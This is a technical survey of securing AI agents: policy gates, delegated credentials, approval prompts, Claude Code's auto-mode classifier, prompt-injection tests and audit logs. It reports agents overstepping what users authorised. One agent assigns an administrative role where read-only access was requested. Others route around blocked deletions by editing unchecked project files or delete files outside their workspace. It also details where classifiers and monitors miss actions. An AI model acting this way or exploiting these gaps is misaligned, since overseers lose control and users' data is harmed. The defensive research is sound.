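If the model follows a planted instruction to forward messages to a stranger, the recipient doesn't fit rule 2, so the call falls through to rule 6 and the gate returns an error. The agent can then carry on with the claim. The attack's wording doesn't matter, because the gate checks only the tool and its arguments against the rules. A claim for €720 reaches rule 5, and the gate escalates it to a person.

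Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a gate that always checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

The difficult part is writing a policy that fits the task. Progent has a language model write one from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. The agent may later need permissions that this policy doesn't grant. In the expense task, for example, it might learn the hotel's address only from a receipt. The language model can propose a new policy after a tool call, which is then compared with the old one by a solver, a program that checks logical conditions exactly.

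Progent adopts a new policy automatically if it allows only tool calls that the current policy already allows. If the new policy would allow even one extra call, the change needs approval. In the tests, only 6% of the updates expanded the agent's permissions.

Shi and colleagues evaluated Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading content with hidden instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies. The researchers added only a general permission to use harmless read-only tools. On the ASB benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones.

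In these runs, the system approved every proposed expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Because automatic approval let updates through even when the solver flagged them, the mathematical guarantee did not contribute to the 1.0% figure. The protection came from GPT-4o writing fairly tight policies and the gate enforcing them. Even with the initial policy frozen, attack success was only 2.5%.

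### From a company's written policy to rules

Most companies already have rules written in ordinary language, such as "basic economy bookings cannot be modified". *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a document containing such rules into a policy gate. The compiler splits the document into clauses and has a language model match each clause to a tool and a condition from a fixed list. It repeats this five times, keeps the rules that most attempts agree on, and uses ordinary code to check whether those rules can work. Once the agent is running, the gate decides without a language model, using only tool results and what the user has said, so a false claim by the agent that "the user has approved this" has no effect.

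The checks were essential. The language model produced 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy, and 37% of them had structural defects. Of the 53 rules it produced from a retail policy, 13% had such defects. One retail clause said to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The resulting rule blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the first step. After repairs and merging duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

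A rule can also be workable but wrong. In a telecoms policy, the instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues found the error when they replayed old conversations through the gate and the rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks the agent had completed successfully. Any company should run a similar replay before it enforces generated rules, since this needs only existing records.

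On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the gate reduced the share of the airline agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. In retail, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. A separate set of handwritten rules, not the gate itself, determined which changes broke the policy. Part of the airline improvement came from the agent making fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. The share of airline tasks completed still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, an increase that could be chance for single attempts but was clearer when the agent had to succeed repeatedly. In retail, task completion fell slightly, from 52.4% to 50.2%, which is well within the noise.

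Limits can block far more ordinary work when that work looks like an attack. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Yu and colleagues replaced a faulty rule about recipients with a broader one that accepted only targets the user had named. Successful attack actions fell from 15 in 105 runs to none, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many legitimate tasks depend on names or addresses the agent finds by reading. The expense agent would have the same trouble if the hotel's address appeared only on the receipt.

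*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) limits an agent's tool calls by tracking where sensitive arguments come from. People write a policy in advance that specifies which sources they trust. Before a payment goes out, a gate checks whether the recipient appears in the user's request or another trusted source. An account number that appears only in a stranger's message fails the check. A call that passes gets its own short-lived permission. In the paper's banking policy, permission to send money expires after 30 seconds and covers one transfer.

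Both teams also ran Progent on AgentDojo for comparison:

| Test | Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four areas, GPT-4o | None | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| | AGENTCAP | 5.1% | 78.4% |
| | Progent | About the same as AGENTCAP | 68.0% |
| Banking only, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model | None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| | NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |

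Progent did worse here than in its developers' own tests, on both security and completed work. Rival developers ran these comparisons with different set-ups, and the banking tests used a much smaller model, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Still, both teams found that a policy written from a single request often excludes values that the task turns out to need. When a user says "pay the bill, like last month", the request contains no account number, so the policy must either use a guessed one or allow any recipient.

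AGENTCAP and NOMOS also had help that Progent did not. People who knew the benchmark's tools wrote AGENTCAP's policies, but froze them before testing. The NOMOS team wrote the banking policy itself and revised it once after seeing its effect on harmless tasks. With the newer GPT-5.4, AGENTCAP reduced attack success from 33.2% to zero, while the agent completed 75.0% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 75.7% without the gate. This result is probably the best indication of what a careful developer can achieve now, but nobody has yet tested AGENTCAP against attackers who adapt to it.

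### Lending an agent authority

Most services use OAuth to establish whose authority an agent has, because a gate inside the product can't prove this to an outside service such as an expense system or mail provider. OAuth is a standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user signs in and agrees to certain permissions. An authorization server records this grant and gives the application a token, which contains or refers to those permissions and usually expires. The application sends the token with each request. If the user withdraws the grant, the server stops issuing new tokens, and services that check for revocation also reject the old ones.

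OAuth fits agents imperfectly. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that it assumes a person is present to consent and one application connects directly to one service. An agent, however, may work for hours and hand tasks to other agents. Developers who use OAuth without changes tend to let the agent reuse the user's own token or give it a permanent key with broad access. If the agent reuses the token, the service's log can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If it has a permanent key, anyone who steals the key can keep using it until somebody notices.

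South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose separating the user's identity from the agent's. A service would receive proof of who the user is, a token identifying the agent, and a delegation token that connects them. The user signs the delegation token, which sets out what the agent may do, when its authority ends and how a service can check whether that authority has been revoked. If a hotel disputed an email from an agent, the mail provider could establish which agent sent it and who had authorized that agent.

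The same idea applies to sub-agents. Under a rule called scope attenuation, an agent can pass on only permissions it already has, and preferably not all of them. If the expense agent starts a sub-agent to read the receipts, the sub-agent might get access to them for ten minutes and no ability to send email. Widening this access would require a new grant.

*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, notes that only the authorization server can narrow a token in ordinary OAuth, so an agent has to go back to the server each time it delegates. AGENTCAP lets agents narrow permissions themselves. If a parent agent's permission has b remaining calls, expires at time e and allows d further handovers, the child's values must satisfy b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d. Because d falls at every step, the chain of delegation has to end. The gateway checks every link back to the original permission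 and rejects the call if anyone has revoked one of them.

AGENTCAP limits how far an agent can apply least privilege when it delegates, because a child agent's permission must cover exactly the same action and resource as its parent's. A parent with access to a whole folder can give the child less time or fewer calls, but cannot restrict it to a single receipt in that folder unless the policy defines a separate permission for each receipt.

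Standards for agent credentials are developing slowly. In July 2026, engineers from companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta published an IETF draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026). It recommends ways to apply OAuth and existing standards for identifying software instead of inventing a new protocol. An IETF working group has since adopted the work under a new name. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an August draft from an Anthropic engineer, adapts the July draft's framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer. Each agent gets an identifier that the platform never reassigns, which would help auditors a great deal because an entry in a service's log would always point to the same agent. These are still drafts, so a product that claims to follow them has not met an agreed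 standard.

### Approving exactly what will run

Delegation specifies what an agent may do in general, but a company may want someone other than the agent to approve a specific risky action. This is separation of duties, the old accounting rule that the person who requests a payment should not also approve it. Jing built a version for agents that run commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate checks it, an executor runs it if approved, and an auditor reviews the log.

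The details of the approval mattered more than the division into roles. In an early version, the gate approved a description of the action, so an agent could obtain approval for a harmless file, replace its contents and have the executor run the replacement. In two of seven such tests, the system deleted a file it should have protected. Jing then made the gate record a hash of the approved file, as the grants in policy P-7 do for attachments, and had the executor check the hash immediately before running the file. Across 31 attempts to alter an action or misuse an approval, the share blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%. The system had also accepted the same approval more than once, so Jing made each approval valid for a single use.

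Jing also tested the whole system on 117 forbidden operations written in disguised forms. With no controls, 98.3% succeeded. A gate that checked the text of commands cut this to 43.6%, and the full set of roles and checks cut it to 30.8%. Adding the operating system's sandbox lowered it to 7.7%. Separation of duties therefore doesn't account for the whole drop, since the last step depended on a sandbox that would also have helped a much simpler design.

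The system's safety controls led it to refuse 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The gate refused none of them. Its rules allowed the agent to use a temporary folder that the sandbox blocked. A developer could fix much of this problem by giving the gate and the sandbox the same list of folders.

The 7.7% figure relies partly on Jing's model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 66 suitable cases against the real sandbox, 5 took effect, almost the same rate, though not always the ones the model had predicted. In one of them, the agent deleted a file outside its workspace because the sandbox restricted deletions only on the disk that contained the workspace. Jing wrote and ran these tests alone on one Windows machine, so the percentages may not carry over to other products. The four faults Jing found in the system's own code are more instructive, and all of them were found by running attacks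 rather than by reviewing the design.

### Harm within the rules

A gate that checks calls one at a time can miss harm that builds up across them. If a policy allows refunds of up to €100, an agent could issue 400 of them. A daily cap would limit the total, but combinations of different actions are harder to control. A support agent may need both to read customer records and to send email, which together are enough to leak the customer database. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting such accumulated effects as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

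AGENTCAP lets a policy forbid an agent from holding two permissions in the same session, and an analysis tool checks every pair before the product goes live. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the tool checked all 28 pairs and confirmed that no allowed pair combined access to sensitive data with a way to send it out. It also found two rules that together made it impossible to delete a customer. This approach doesn't cover an agent that reads sensitive data in one session, saves it in memory and sends it out in a later one. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking across sessions to future work.

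Some attacks use only permitted actions. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product over other valid choices. In 8 of 288 runs in the banking tests of NOMOS, the agent sent an injected payment to an account already in the customer's history. The benchmark counted no successful attacks because the money did not reach the attacker, but the customer still paid the wrong person. A stricter rule could require every payee to appear in the user's request, but it would also block requests such as "like last month".

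Often, nobody knows the right limits until the user asks for something. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers a browser agent whose user wants it to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent needs to open that issue and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent no longer needs to write anything, but by now it has read text that an attacker may have planted. Clearing the agent's memory would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Limits are also harder to enforce in a browser, because the agent's tool calls may be clicks at screen coordinates, and a rule about coordinates can't distinguish "post comment" from "delete project". One solution is to apply the rules to the web requests that the clicks produce.

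Setting these limits takes work that many deployers will not do. AGENTCAP needed an action, a resource and a list of permitted purposes for every tool in the benchmark, with sensitive arguments marked. NOMOS needed a list of 34 possible conditions for three kinds of customer service. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories by February 2026, and few users are likely to write rules for each tool they use.

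Some limits can be less detailed. Progent lets a company set fixed rules for all tasks, which task-specific rules can't override. A company could begin by blocking the few most damaging actions, capping daily spending and keeping production credentials away from agents that don't need them. Those limits would have protected Lemkin's database, and a company can set them without predicting what users will ask for.

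## Asking for approval before risky actions

Fixed limits can't determine whether an agent should delete a particular branch of code or write to a particular client, because that depends on what the user wants at the time. Agent products usually leave such decisions to the user. The promise that the user approves risky actions holds only if the product asks at the right moments and the user actually considers the question. Most of the public evidence on both points concerns Claude Code, and much of it comes from its developer, Anthropic.

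### Prompts, plans and watching

An approval prompt pauses the agent and shows the user one proposed action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user has to work out what each command would do and whether the task calls for it, often dozens of times in a session and in the middle of other work.

In a plan review, the user makes one longer decision before the work starts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how Claude reads the project, runs some commands to explore it and writes a plan before editing any source code. The user can change the plan, send it back or approve it. After approving it, the user can either review each edit or switch to auto mode, in which a second model does the reviewing. Judging a plan takes more thought than judging a command, but the user is already thinking about the task. A sensible plan may still leave out a command that later causes damage.

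The user can also let the agent work without asking for approval, watch it, and step in if something looks wrong. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a common version where a developer hands over a bounded task and stays nearby but mostly uninvolved. Watching takes steady attention and quick reactions. This approach suits work that the user can undo, since stopping the agent after it has sent the wrong email doesn't help much.

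### Most prompts get a yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes the difference to approval fatigue, the habit of clicking "approve" without reading after too many prompts.

These two figures don't prove it. If one proposed command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users also reject plans simply because they dislike the design. Anthropic doesn't report whether plan reviewers catch dangerous steps.

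Even when a product asks for approval by default, many of its users may have changed their settings to stop it from asking. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rule to let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

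### One dangerous prompt among the routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to test whether people read permission prompts. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

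The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have caught 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

People also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, which could account for part of the drop. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts would probably help but is unlikely to be enough.

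The exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers weren't risking their own code, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it would delete their employer's database. A clearly dangerous command is probably also easier for a model to recognise than a real mistake, which tends to look like part of the task. Anthropic gives no matching figures for harmless commands, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms each kind of reviewer raised.

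Anthropic was also studying its own product and has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), though the most active developers may have been the first to adopt the feature. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that these problems probably don't reverse the result for commands of this kind.

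### How auto mode decides

Auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and became available to all Claude Code users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It hands most approval decisions to a classifier, here a second language model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design, and the later documentation gives the current order of checks:

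1. **Existing rules.** If the user or employer has written a rule to allow, deny or ask about an action, that rule normally decides. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that are broad enough to let any code run.
2. **Reading and project edits.** Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, mostly go ahead without a check. Anthropic reasons that developers can review the edits later through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code.
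3. **Fast filter.** Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. It gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **Second look.** If the filter objects, the classifier considers the action again and reasons before it answers.
5. **Fallback.** If the classifier still objects, Claude has to find another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

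In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent's explanations from leading the classifier to a bad decision, and it keeps instructions planted in a web page away from the classifier. A separate check scans tool results for such instructions and warns the agent. Withholding the explanations and results also leaves the classifier with less information. If the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether that ID came from a search or the agent made it up.

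Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code, even if it would normally allow them. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, which may remove the message. Anthropic therefore recommends a "deny" rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

### Eight caught, forty blocked by mistake

In March 2026, Anthropic measured the classifier's mistakes on two sets of real actions. On 10,000 tool calls by its employees, the false-positive rate was 0.4%. On 52 "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, the false-negative rate was 17%. The fast filter alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

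Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are dangerous. At these rates, auto mode blocks about 8 of the dangerous calls and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only one block in six stops anything dangerous. Users can tolerate this because after a mistaken block, the agent usually just tries again without affecting the user. The roughly two dangerous calls that auto mode misses could do much more harm.

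The miss rate is also uncertain. It corresponds to about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite colleagues' work. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change made it worse overall. The company advised users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and repeated this advice in August.

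Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

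That total includes attacks Anthropic had seen while making the changes. Apollo's results on a separate set of attacks, which it never shared, are better evidence that the improvement was real. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

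### Prompt injections and harm in real sessions

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try prompt injections on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and did not show them to Anthropic beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, in which a separate reviewer decides on approvals.

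The zero is due more to the Claude models than to auto mode. With permission checks bypassed, attacks on Claude succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Auto-review appears to have stopped more attacks, since 19.03% succeeded when GPT-5.6 Sol ran with full access. Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, not against auto mode, and used its own browser connection, so it didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

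In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but asks for more independent confirmation. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with an ordinary-looking command. The command actually runs a second package that steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, since nothing in the command looks wrong. A sandbox without network access would stop the theft even if the classifier missed the attack.

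Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

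This is weaker evidence than the study with testers, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if the reviewers are just as good. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

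### Why an independent test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, reports the worst figure for auto mode. It tested Claude Code on 128 routine maintenance requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale files. Many were deliberately vague. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range that includes colleagues' jobs. An answer key for each request listed what the agent was allowed to change.

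The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were not permitted under the key. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81.0%) and blocked 19.8% of the permitted actions.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions the classifier never checked. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting files in storage, it often edited the project file that listed them instead. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, so all 51 out-of-scope edits went through. Version control is little help if such a file controls a live system and the change takes effect immediately. Among the actions that the classifier did check, it missed 64 of 91, or 70.3%.

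Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions, where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards. Ji and colleagues built their tasks so that permitted and forbidden targets looked almost alike, and they warn against comparing the two rates directly.

They also describe their answer key as a mechanical reading of each request, but a later study casts doubt on this. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reused the tasks with newer versions of three products. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions their agents proposed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so no reviewer, human or automated, could have known those rules.

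The 81% therefore shouldn't be read as the rate at which auto mode ignores limits it knows about. But the answer key doesn't explain the whole result. Anthropic says that anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and one of its examples of an action to block is guessing which job to cancel when the user says "cancel my job". A classifier that followed this rule strictly would have blocked many more of these actions.

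### Approving a batch with stated limits

Yang and colleagues also tested requests that do state the limits. The three products were Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code and Qwen Code have similar two-stage classifiers that don't receive tool results, while Codex's reviewer receives shortened results and can look up information itself. The researchers recorded each agent's proposed actions, then resubmitted them to the same product's reviewer with one sentence added to the request. This sentence might, for example, limit a clean-up to development files that belong to Alex and to the login system.

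| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The Claude Code figures rest on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and its classifier was inconsistent. It approved 13 of them in the original run, then 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted them. But the direction is the same for all three products, and one sentence reduced both kinds of error. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model didn't reduce both, and for Codex, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84.

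The extra sentence also changed what the agents tried to do. When the researchers reran all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed any out-of-scope actions. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

These results support asking the user to approve a bounded batch instead of each action or a general goal. In the expense task, the employee could approve six claims for the June trip, up to €900 in total, and one email to the hotel, all before the end of the day. This replaces seven prompts with one that the employee has a reason to read. The reviewer can also check each action against these limits, and so can an auditor if the product records them as a grant tied to recipients and amounts. An ordinary plan sets such limits only if it names its targets, for example by listing eleven branches to delete instead of saying "Delete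 the old branches."

One careless approval of a batch can authorize many wrong actions. None of these studies tested whether people notice a planted error in a batch. Yang and colleagues also took their sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct, as a busy user's wouldn't always be.

The reviewers were unreliable even when the limits were clear. In one such run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, mostly because the harm seemed small or reversible. Where a limit concerns an amount, a recipient or a list of names, a policy gate should enforce it, because a gate applies the rule however minor the damage looks.

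Some limits also depend on information that the classifier doesn't have. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. Yang and colleagues ran a reconstructed reviewer on several models. It missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when it was given the limits but no tool results, and 4% when it was given the results too. Anthropic hides tool results from its classifier to protect it from planted instructions, so showing them would weaken that protection. As a compromise, ordinary code could look up the job's owner and pass on only that fact. Claude Code already does something similar when it checks for unsaved work before a command that would discard it.

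### From approving to interrupting

People who use agents a lot are more likely to stop approving individual actions. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of agent autonomy based on millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions used it in over 40%, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

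Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from checking each step to intervening when something seems wrong. The study's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also gives a simpler possible cause for some of the change. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so users who had always wanted it to act more independently may simply have taken time to change the setting.

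Users can oversee an agent by interrupting it, but a product that relies on this can't promise that they will approve risky actions beforehand, because interruptions often come after the action. Users may also interrupt to correct the agent's approach, so a higher interruption rate among experienced users doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions. The longest stretches of unattended work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, which is a long time to watch a screen.

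The agent can make up for some of this by asking questions. On complex tasks, Claude paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Auto mode partly works against this by encouraging Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions.

In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at a customer company describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking in when needed. For work that affects other teams, such as reviewing colleagues' code, the engineer goes back to approving each action. This seems sensible, because colleagues haven't agreed to the risk and may not notice a mistake until later.

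### What a person still approves

With auto mode on, a person does not approve every action. A person usually doesn't approve risky actions either, because the classifier usually blocks actions it flags as risky and leaves Claude to find another way. An accurate description would say that a second model reviews most actions that could do harm outside the project, and that a person approves those the customer has reserved for people. The classifier's approval of an email would not satisfy policy P-7, which requires a grant from a signed-in person.

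Customers can still require approval for particular actions. An explicit "ask" rule triggers a prompt even in auto mode, and an organisation can require approval for particular connected tools, such as email. A company could therefore promise that a person approves every external email, provided the agent has no other way to send one. People may pay more attention to a prompt they see only twice a day than to their fiftieth of the afternoon, but Anthropic's study doesn't show how much more, so the company would still need to test its approvers.

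The starting mode matters because many customers never change it. Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made it the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, though administrators can turn it off.

In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. The evidence for this step is thinner because all the safety figures in the announcement come from Claude Code, where much of the work is on files that a developer can restore. An assistant that handles email and calendars can undo fewer of its actions, and Anthropic's tests on coding commands don't show how well the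 classifier judges whether a message should go to a particular client.

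## Recording what the agent did

When an assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong client, the company needs to find out who asked for the email, what the agent attached and which check failed to stop it. The company can find this out only if someone decided beforehand what to record. The record also has to include more than the harness's own logs.

### What one entry needs

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, its target and arguments, the permission that covers it, its session, and evidence of where the request came from. For a working log, this comes to about nine fields:

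| Field | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Connects the action to a person, including when one agent passes work to another |
| Agent and model version | An update can change behavior, so test results may no longer apply |
| Policy version | The same email may comply with version 3 and break version 4 |
| Tool | Separates sending an email from saving a draft |
| Arguments | Most rules concern the recipient, the file or the amount |
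| Grant | Connects the action to a recorded permission |
| Result | Separates completed actions from failed and blocked ones |
| Time | Shows whether the approval came first |
| Linking identifier | Lets the auditor find the same action in another system's log |

An entry for tx-19, the email to the outside lawyer that met policy P-7, could look like this:

```
{
  "id":           "tx-19",
  "time":         "2026-03-04T10:02:14Z",
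  "requested_by": "user:alvarez",
  "agent":        "document-agent 2.4",
  "model":        "example-model-2026-02-10",
  "policy":       "P-7, version 3",
  "tool":         "send_email",
  "arguments":    { "to": "counsel@lawfirm.example",
                    "attachment_sha256": "9f2c...e41a" },
  "inputs":       ["tx-17", "tx-18"],
  "grant":        "g-5531",
  "result":       "accepted by gateway, message m-88213",
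  "writer":       "agent harness"
}
```

The firm, addresses and version numbers are fictional. The result field contains the gateway's message number, which an auditor can use to find the email in the delivery log. The "inputs" field lists the earlier tool calls whose results were in the model's context. After a prompt injection, the email's entry may look normal, and an investigator has to trace the inputs back to the web page or message that contained the planted instruction. This is one reason to log reads as well as changes. The log also needs entries for blocked calls.

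Only four seconds separate the approval of tx-19 from its delivery, so if the gateway's clock were five seconds slow, the email would appear to have left before anyone approved it. Synchronising the clocks helps, but it is better for the gateway to look up the grant before it sends the email and write the grant's number in its own log.

A developer can often request a model by a general name that the provider later points at a newer version. The log should therefore record both the requested name and the exact version used.

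### Traces for debugging

Developers already collect much of this information to find bugs. They usually store it as traces, which break a run into timed steps called spans. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for such data, has conventions for AI agents that define spans for model calls, agent runs and tool calls. They also set common names for fields such as the agent, the requested model, the model that answered, the tool and the number of tokens used, so companies do not have to translate between different vendors' formats.

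Tracing also provides a ready-made identifier for linking records across systems. Each service can include the trace's number in the request it sends to the next service, so that the harness and the mail gateway log the same number. The firm could have used this number to match tx-31 to other systems' records. The number helps an auditor find records but doesn't prove where a request came from, because any program that makes a request can put a number in it.

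Traces are often poor evidence for a claim about every action. Many teams keep only a sample of them, since 1% of runs may be enough to find out why an agent is slow. OpenTelemetry's standard component for sending spans in batches discards new ones when its queue is full. The OpenTelemetry conventions also make tool arguments and results optional, because they may contain sensitive data. A developer who follows the defaults could record that an email tool ran but not the recipient. Developers usually have to add their own fields for grants and policy versions.

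A company can use the same events for both purposes. It can sample the traces and delete them after a few weeks, and separately record every consequential action in an audit log with fixed fields and restricted deletion. The company must decide whether, if the audit log's storage fails, the agent should stop until the log works again or continue without a record. Stopping makes sense for external emails and payments, while a missing entry for reading a public web page may be acceptable.

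### Hash chains and checkpoints

An audit log is of little use if someone can quietly edit it after a dispute begins. The usual protection is a hash chain. Let e_i be the i-th entry and H a cryptographic hash function. Starting from a fixed value h_0, the log computes

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

where || means joining the two pieces of data. Each hash depends on the new entry and, through the previous hash, on every earlier one. If someone changes the recipient in entry 2, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different h_2, then a different h_3, and so on to the end. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two has the same effect.

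Someone with control of the whole log can still change entry 2, recompute every later hash and save the new chain. To make such a change detectable, the firm regularly sends the latest hash, called a checkpoint, to a party it doesn't control, such as a customer, an auditor or a public timestamping service. If the firm later rewrites an entry from before the checkpoint, the recomputed chain no longer matches it. With the common hash function SHA-256, a checkpoint is only 32 bytes, and the recipient can't read any emails from it.

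A checkpoint protects log entries only once the other party has received it. If the firm sends one every midnight, somebody could rewrite or delete the afternoon's entries at 11 pm. Hourly checkpoints would leave less time for this. The firm could also keep two versions of the log and send different checkpoints to different customers, so the recipients need to compare their checkpoints or use one public list.

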